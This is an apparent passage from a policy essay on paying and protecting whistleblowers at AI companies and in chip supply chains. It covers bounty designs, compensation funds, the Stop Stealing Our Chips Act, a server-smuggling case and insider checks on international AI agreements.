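Bug bounties already pay by severity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI now offers up to $30,000 for critical flaws in its main products and $100,000 for exceptional ones, before bonuses for clear reports and loyal researchers. A programme for insiders could publish a similar list, with perhaps $250,000 for a suppressed test result and $3 million for a large undeclared training run. The amounts would have to be much higher than for bugs, because even a guaranteed payout of $172,000, OpenAI's maximum with bonuses, would cover only about 14 percent of the $1.2 million that retaliation costs the engineer on average.

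A fixed sum gives an insider no reason to wait for the penalty to grow, though she might wait if she expected the listed sums to rise. When OpenAI raised its rates, it also topped up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days, and a programme for insiders could do the same.

Fixed sums can also arrive sooner. In October 2026 the Justice Department began paying for tips about health care and federal benefits fraud as soon as prosecutors bring charges. A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026) explains that whistleblowers can still claim larger awards from other programmes later. But the department pays only $10,000 to $30,000, decides the amount itself and allows no appeal. Legal 500's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Program Paying Up To $30,000 For Tips* (2026) notes a concern that such sums will attract tips about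 small frauds and distract investigators from large ones. An early $30,000 could help an AI engineer pay a lawyer, but it is unlikely to persuade her to risk $2 million.

A bounty could cover dangers that break no law if experts decided the awards. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities suggested that AI companies run contests in which a panel of judges awards prizes for discovering dangers, and estimated that a trial would cost up to $500,000. The proposal was for outsiders, but a panel could judge an insider's evidence in much the same way. The panel would need access to confidential results, and the company should not choose its members. The more discretion the panel has, the harder it is for an employee to predict whether she will be paid.

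#### Payment for lost income

Compensating a whistleblower for her losses is often cheaper than offering a prize large enough to justify the risk of reporting. If a fund promised the engineer 80 percent of a $2 million loss, it would pay $1.6 million if she suffered retaliation and nothing otherwise. The fund would also cover reports about dangers that break no law, because she would have to show only that she reported in good faith and lost money as a result.

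*AI and integrity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that donors should compensate AI whistleblowers for part of what they give up, leaving them with "a hit but not a huge one". The remaining loss is useful because someone who gives up half a fortune to speak is more believable than someone who gives up nothing. The post also proposes an integrity prize.

*Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) models how rewards can distort companies' hiring, and finds that rewards based on a worker's productivity work better than rewards based on what the employer gains from the offence. Pay is a rough measure of productivity, so this theoretical result slightly favours tying rewards to an employee's salary and equity.

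The money could also come from the company. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting shares vest early for employees who suffer retaliation, and compare the incentive to that of an SEC bounty. Ganz and Koch would ideally send civil penalties to the person harmed. If that penalty were the fine of 1 percent of revenue that Gitau and colleagues propose, an engineer unlawfully dismissed from a company with revenue of $20 billion could receive $200 million, a hundred times her loss in the example. Some employees might then try to provoke their own dismissal.

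Even modest compensation could tempt someone to file a report if she expects to lose her job anyway. The trustee should therefore require a dated report, ask whether the company had already planned the dismissal, and subtract what she earns in her next job from the compensation.

#### Legal defence funds

AI insiders can already get some financial help. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* lists three organisations that provide free legal advice and may pay other costs: LASST, Psst.org and The Signals Network. Each decides which cases to support and how much to grant. They reimburse costs and do not pay rewards, so an employee does not have to prove that the company broke the law.

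LASST specialises in AI safety. Its fund can pay for lawyers, court fees and technical experts in cases that raise US legal issues, according to AIWI's *LASST*. Whistleblowers do not have to prove financial need, and supporters such as journalists and relatives can apply too. The fund does not cover living expenses, but Psst.org and The Signals Network can help with those while a case continues, and with therapy and personal security. Psst.org also matches workers with similar concerns so they can disclose them together, which could make it harder for a company to single anyone out.

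Legal fees in retaliation cases commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000, according to AIWI. A grant that covered them in full would remove an important obstacle, especially for contractors, but would do little to make up for $2 million in lost equity.

The industry could finance a larger fund. A levy of 0.01 percent on revenue of $20 billion would raise $2 million a year, enough to cover one loss like the engineer's. But companies should not choose the fund's board, since the board would be paying people who exposed them. Donors would have more freedom, but a company might accuse them of buying its trade secrets, so they should pay only for reports made lawfully to someone entitled to receive them. Auditors are not well suited to financing rewards while the companies they audit pay their fees. Brundage and colleagues call for payment models that would make auditors less dependent on those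 companies. If an independent body paid the auditors, it could pay whistleblowers from the same budget.

#### A bounty in the audit contract

A company could agree to a bounty as part of its audit. Before the audit began, it might deposit $5 million with a neutral third party and promise to give the auditor every result on dangerous biological capabilities. The engineer would receive money from the deposit if she showed that the company had withheld the worse of the two biology results. She would have to prove only that the company broke its promise, not that it broke the law.

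This is probably easier to establish than a violation, because the auditor can look for the missing result. If half of true reports led to a payment, she would break even with a bounty of $2.4 million, or $1.2 million if the contract also halved her risk of retaliation. The contract could also permit her to discuss the relevant trade secrets with the auditor.

An honest company would expect to get its deposit back, and accepting the bounty would make its declarations more believable. A company with something to hide could refuse the bounty or insist on narrow terms. Auditors could make this harder by using standard terms and stating in their reports whether the company accepted them.

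Staff could abuse the bounty by creating the errors it pays for. For example, the employee who prepares the company's declaration could leave out a test and ask a friend to report it. The contract could pay the full amount for reports of deliberate concealment, much less for reports of honest mistakes, and nothing to anyone who caused the error on purpose. An arbitrator should make these decisions instead of the auditor, who might benefit from the publicity of discovering a scandal.

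Payment could also expose the whistleblower. If the deposit shrank a week after the auditor asked about the biology test, the company would know that somebody had reported it. The third party could pay the engineer through her lawyer and wait until the end of the year to tell the company about withdrawals.

### Auditors, safety staff and participants

Beri and Baker suggest that auditors may not need the same rewards as other people, because they already have strong incentives to find and report wrongdoing. An auditor who could earn a bounty might also leave a discovery out of the audit report and take it to a regulator instead. The case for excluding auditors from bounties is weaker if the company suppresses the report or the audit firm ignores what its employee found.

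The same reasoning could exclude most of the best witnesses inside AI companies. A court or agency could easily treat researchers who test models for dangerous abilities the way the SEC treats compliance staff, since finding problems is their job. A better rule would deny them a bounty for finding a danger but allow one if managers conceal it. The SEC's 120-day wait for compliance staff would be too long, because many AI audits would be over by then. A wait of one or two weeks would suit AI releases better, with no wait if managers are hiding the danger.

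Witnesses may also have taken part in the wrongdoing. The engineer might have run the gentler test herself because her manager told her to. In Beri and Baker's sample of 30 whistleblowers, between 20 and 33 percent were complicit. *Whistle Blowing*, an economic analysis of the False Claims Act, observes that the main witnesses to secret, planned crimes are often implicated, so authorities may have to offer them both immunity and a reward.

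The Justice Department's new programme excludes anyone who "meaningfully participated" in the crime, but it may pay a person who was "plainly among the least culpable". That rule seems about right for AI companies. An engineer who followed an order could receive a reduced award, while the manager who gave the order might get a lighter penalty in return for confessing, but no money.

### The case against paying

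Business groups say rewards encourage false reports. The National Whistleblower Center replies that there is no evidence for this, and that programmes pay only after a prosecutor has checked the information and used it to win a case. This reply addresses deliberate lies well, but not the expense of sorting weak tips, which would be unusually high for AI safety because experts would have to check them. A small refundable fee for claiming a bounty might discourage speculative claims, but it would also discourage people with little money.

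Paying for reports of lawful dangers would be harder to defend than paying for reports of violations. A company can read the law to learn what it must not do, but an expert panel might decide after a reasonable release that it was dangerous enough to earn someone $3 million. Companies could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing to the list of rewards in advance. Rewards for reporting concealment are less open to this objection, because a company knows whether it has hidden a result it promised to disclose.

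Some strong supporters of whistleblowers do not ask for bounties. Ganz and Koch's list of best practices for AI whistleblowing law includes protection, compensation and fines for retaliation, but no reward for a successful report. In the example, halving the risk of retaliation improves the engineer's position by $600,000, while doubling the $1 million penalty improves it by only $30,000. Better protection also helps employees who report dangers that break no law, and who would therefore never receive a share of a penalty.

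Beri and Baker support rewards, but warn that companies might use a very generous programme as a reason to resist audits. They suggest governments might introduce rewards gradually, perhaps starting with a few laws and adding more. But starting with small payments would be a mistake, because if a trial offered $30,000 and no senior researcher came forward, nobody would learn whether $3 million would have worked.

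## Can insider reports help enforce limits on chips and computing power?

Limits on computing hardware largely avoid the two main problems with bounties for hidden test results: hiding a result may be legal, and experts may disagree about whether a test was fair. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a company that ships them without the required licence breaks the law. A packer can know enough to report a violation just from knowing what is in the box and where it is going.

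### Why these limits suit bounties

An illegal shipment leaves a record in purchase orders, serial numbers, customs forms and payments. Several people also have to order, pack, move and install the hardware. An investigator can check a tip against the records, and a court can calculate the maximum fine, which is twice the value of the shipment.

A limit on the computing power used to train a model would be almost as easy to check. The total is roughly the number of chips times the useful operations each performs per second times the number of seconds. If 100,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second for 90 days, the total is about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold at which California's SB 53 applies. An engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster could work this out without seeing the model. For the same reason, unaccounted compute is one of the few things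 for which Brundage and colleagues propose a bounty.

Insiders can also supply evidence of intent, which shipping records rarely contain. Export violations are crimes only if they are wilful. Even for civil fines, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the rules, reportedly wants evidence that the company knew what it was doing, according to Lawfare. Lawfare also reports that the US government learned that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made chips for Huawei, the Chinese technology company, after an outside research firm, TechInsights, examined a Huawei chip and told TSMC, which told the government. Millions of chips had reached China by then.

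### The bills to reward reports of smuggling

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would put BIS in charge of paying whistleblower rewards. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced it in April 2025, and a House version followed that November. The Senate passed the bill with changes on 20 May 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. It passed unanimously, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Warner's office. The House appears not to have voted on it since.

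Like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the reward bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027. Congress sometimes attaches such bills to the annual defence act (NDAA). *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman's opinion article in Townhall, attacks three chip proposals under negotiation for this year's act. The reward bill is not one of them.

The bill closely follows the SEC's programme, allowing anonymous reports and offering awards of 10 to 30 percent of the fine collected. The House version pays only if the collected fine exceeds $1 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate's replacement text, which congress.wiki (2026) reproduces, sets no minimum. Under that text, whistleblowers would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury to receive an award. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a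 report was credible and, if so, to open an investigation.

Fines from cases that began with or depended on a whistleblower would go into a special fund to pay for awards and the handling of reports. Once all outstanding awards were paid, BIS could spend what remained on enforcement. Grunewald, who also wrote *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* for IAPS, an AI policy think tank, expects the programme to pay for itself.

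Both versions explicitly allow awards to people who are not US citizens. Cleary Gottlieb notes that the SEC also pays foreigners, although its statute does not address their eligibility. Foreigners' eligibility matters more for chip controls because many of the people who handle smuggled chips live in Asia.

Recent settlements suggest how large the awards could be. *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push* reports that David Peters, the official in charge of export enforcement, told a congressional hearing about settlements of $252 million with Applied Materials and $95 million with Cadence Design Systems. A whistleblower who qualified for the maximum share would have received about $76 million from the first or $29 million from the second. At that share, the AI company engineer in the earlier example needed a $40 million penalty to break even, so an engineer with the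 same losses and odds would have had a financial reason to report either company. At the minimum share of 10 percent, she would need a $120 million penalty.

The Senate text has some weaknesses. BIS "may" pay an award but is not required to, and the text provides no appeal. The award is a share of a fine, so a tip that led only to prison sentences or the seizure of the chips would probably earn nothing. The text also copies the SEC's 120-day wait for compliance staff. They can skip the wait to prevent "significant financial harm", but chip smuggling mainly threatens national security. Congress could fix this by extending the exception to national security harm.

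BIS would also need staff to follow up the tips. At the same hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove pointed out that BIS had only 11 officers abroad checking where exported goods ended up. *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*, a law firm's guide in The National Law Review, lists the Justice Department's existing reward programme as another way to report export violations, so potential whistleblowers need not wait for Congress.

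### Dummy servers in a warehouse

A 2026 case shows that many people can see parts of a smuggling operation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A shipping firm repackaged them in unmarked boxes, and large numbers went on to China. For the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun and an associate allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto some of the dummies.

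The manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Sun pleaded guilty in October. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's (2026) *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Prosecutors have not charged the company. Asianet Newsable's *SMCI Clears Senior Management In Export Control Investigation* reports that the company's own investigation found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, but that the company disciplined or dismissed staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its rules.

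When prosecutors announced the charges, they did not say whether a tip had started the investigation. The table lists people who could have sent one. The repackaging, false documents and dummies come from the indictment, and the rest of the table is an inference about what such staff would normally notice.

| Possible whistleblower | What they might have seen | What could have stopped them |
|---|---|---|
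| Purchasing staff at the Asian buyer | Servers ordered for the company that it never installed | Their own executives were involved |
| Packers at the shipping firm | Servers going into unmarked boxes for China | Not knowing that this was illegal |
| Warehouse workers | Thousands of servers that did not work | Fear of dismissal, with little help from US law |
| The manufacturer's sales and support staff | A huge customer that seldom asked for technical help | Loyalty to a co-founder |
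| The manufacturer's compliance staff | Documents that did not match | The 120-day wait for a reward |

A warehouse worker's tip could have been especially useful, because inspectors who knew about the dummies could have asked to switch some of them on. Many servers could have shipped during the wait for compliance staff. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China in about three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025.

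The maximum fine for that $510 million would be $1.02 billion, and a whistleblower's share could in theory reach $306 million. But if the government collected only $5 million from the Asian buyer and nobody else paid, her award would be at most $1.5 million. The bill therefore gives people a much stronger incentive to report large American companies than the small intermediaries that smugglers often use. Congress could correct this by guaranteeing a minimum award for a tip that stops a large shipment.

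### Staff as inspectors of an international agreement

Export controls apply to companies that a government can fine, but an agreement between countries to limit AI development would have to work even if a government was cheating. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how states could check one another's use of thousands of advanced chips over several months. They propose six layers of checks, of which three are technical and three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies.

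The personnel checks rely on AI projects involving many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. These lists leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as the people who build and maintain data centres. Baker and colleagues set out who would know about each type of cheating.

| Violation | Who would probably know |
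|---|---|
| False statements about a declared project | Its researchers and engineers, the officials who ordered the deception, and anyone who tampered with the technical checks |
| Secret work in a known data centre | The same groups, plus staff who manage the computing cluster |
| A secret data centre | All of these, plus builders, guards, maintenance crews, suppliers of chips and power, and finance and legal staff |

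#### Private visits

A government that controls the phones and computers around an employee can defeat ordinary encryption, for example by filming her screen. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that employees talk to inspectors in person, in a building the inspectors have secured. The agreement would require the inspected country to send relevant employees there regularly for visits of equal length, so that a visit would give no sign that someone had reported anything.

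Sending everyone would be impractical at companies with 100,000 employees, so the inspectors would concentrate on the most relevant staff. The country might lie about who those are, but inspectors could compare its list with scientific publications and social media, and ask visitors questions that only someone in that job could answer. Any impostor the country sent would also be another person who could reveal the deception.

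Interviews can also expose lies that no interviewee meant to reveal. For example, two engineers describing a made-up training run may give different start dates. More reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

#### The supervised room

An engineer may know what ran on her cluster without knowing what her country declared. Baker and colleagues describe a room where she could compare the two. The company loads its declarations, such as training code and records of how it divided its computing power, onto a personal computer. The inspectors extract a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files, to confirm that the company made the same claims elsewhere. The engineer then reads the parts about her own work. A representative of each side supervises her, but neither can see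 the screen or the keyboard.

The inspectors know the employee has read the declaration, and the company knows they have not seen its code. The company also can't see which passages she studies most closely. She should give her answer later, in the inspectors' building, because the company's representative would hear any objection she made in the room. An auditor at an AI company could use the same arrangement to let staff check management's declarations.

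The two sides would agree beforehand which questions inspectors may ask. Employees could describe a violation and say where to look for evidence, but could not hand over models or code. They could also tell the company if inspectors pressed them for trade secrets.

Baker and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers only when someone can independently confirm what they report, to discourage invented claims.

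### Combining people with technical checks

The technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like electricity use. All three still need substantial research, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews could start fairly soon.

Once the technical checks exist, staff could report attempts to defeat them, such as designing a fake workload or tampering with a sensor. Few people have the skills to do this. One academic estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, so inspectors might be able to give most of them a chance to speak.

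Staff can also notice cheating that is too small for the sensors to detect. If power measurements are accurate to within 5 percent, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the use of 5,000, enough for a large project, but the engineers who run the site would know. The technical records could in turn provide the independent confirmation that a whistleblower's report needs to earn a reward.

A determined government would attack several layers of verification at once, although Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent". The officials who paid for a way around the sensors would also choose loyal people to install it, who would be unlikely to report it. If sensors detect no violation and insiders report none, that is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than it would be if the two methods failed independently.

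### Citizens who report on their own government

The idea of relying on citizens is much older than AI. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the wartime project to build the atomic bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, argued that every citizen should help verify a ban on nuclear weapons, an approach he called "societal verification". A treaty would require each country to pass a law giving its people the right and duty to report violations to an international body.

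A German case shows why he wanted such a law. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have an air force. In March 1929 the magazine *Die Weltbühne* published an article about secret military flying by Walter Kreiser, an aviation engineer and journalist. In 1931 a German court sentenced Kreiser and the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets. Kreiser fled to France, and Ossietzky went to prison. The Allied inspectors had left Germany in 1927, so the two men could not have reported in confidence to inspectors in the country.

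Rotblat's law would have given them a defence, but only if the court had respected it. Other countries can check whether a government has passed such a law much more easily than whether its police will obey it.

### Where the idea is weakest

A government that punishes disclosure can question everyone who returns from the inspectors' building and threaten their families. Giving everyone equal visits hides who spoke, but the government could still punish the whole team. The danger extends beyond dictatorships. Of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, four received death threats, and three of those four worked for private companies.

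Classified projects are even harder, because a government may refuse to admit that their staff exist. An American engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret military project would today risk prosecution, so the United States would have to change its law before expecting China to do the same. Inspectors could ask only a narrow question, such as whether a site had used more computing power than its government declared. They could also rely on people outside the project, such as an electrician who connects a building to the grid. She could notice without a security clearance that the building uses as much power as a data centre, but she would need to know which data centres her country has declared to tell whether this one was missing from the list.

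A small, carefully chosen team could defeat most of these measures, because it has fewer witnesses and each is less likely to report. If 15 loyal people each had a 0.1 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be 1.5 percent, compared with 95 percent for 300 people with a 1 percent chance each. Baker and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether rewards and protection could overcome a serious effort to keep a project small and loyal. A secret data centre would still need builders and suppliers, so personnel checks are probably better at finding hidden data centres than hidden projects inside known ones.

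A rival could also plant a false report to force an inspection of a sensitive site. Withholding the reward would not prevent this, since the rival wants the inspection and can pay the informant itself. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a country has a secret data centre. If it has one, there is a 20 percent chance that someone reports it, and if it doesn't, there is a 2 percent chance that a rival plants a report. After one report, the chance that the data centre exists is about 17 percent, which justifies checking satellite images but not making an accusation. If the images show unexplained cooling equipment, which might appear at 80 percent of real sites and 10 percent of innocent ones, the chance rises to about 62 percent, and an inspection becomes reasonable. Inspectors from countries outside the dispute would have less reason to exploit a false report.

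Some whistleblowers would have to leave their country. Baker and colleagues suggest offering them asylum, while Beri and Baker recommend witness protection and S visas, which the United States gives to foreigners who help criminal investigations. The law caps these visas at 250 a year. The Senate's chip bill would pay a foreign warehouse worker who reported smuggling, but it would not give her a visa. It would also let BIS share her information with foreign police if BIS considers their assurances of confidentiality appropriate. If any of those police officers were working with the smugglers, the smugglers could learn her name.

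An agreement could protect whistleblowers before deciding whether to pay them, because confirming a report might take years and someone in danger cannot wait that long. A whistleblower should be able to leave the country with her close family as soon as inspectors judge her report credible and made in good faith, and receive the reward only if they later confirm it. A neutral country would be a better destination than a rival, because asylum in a rival country would make it easier for her government to call her a spy.
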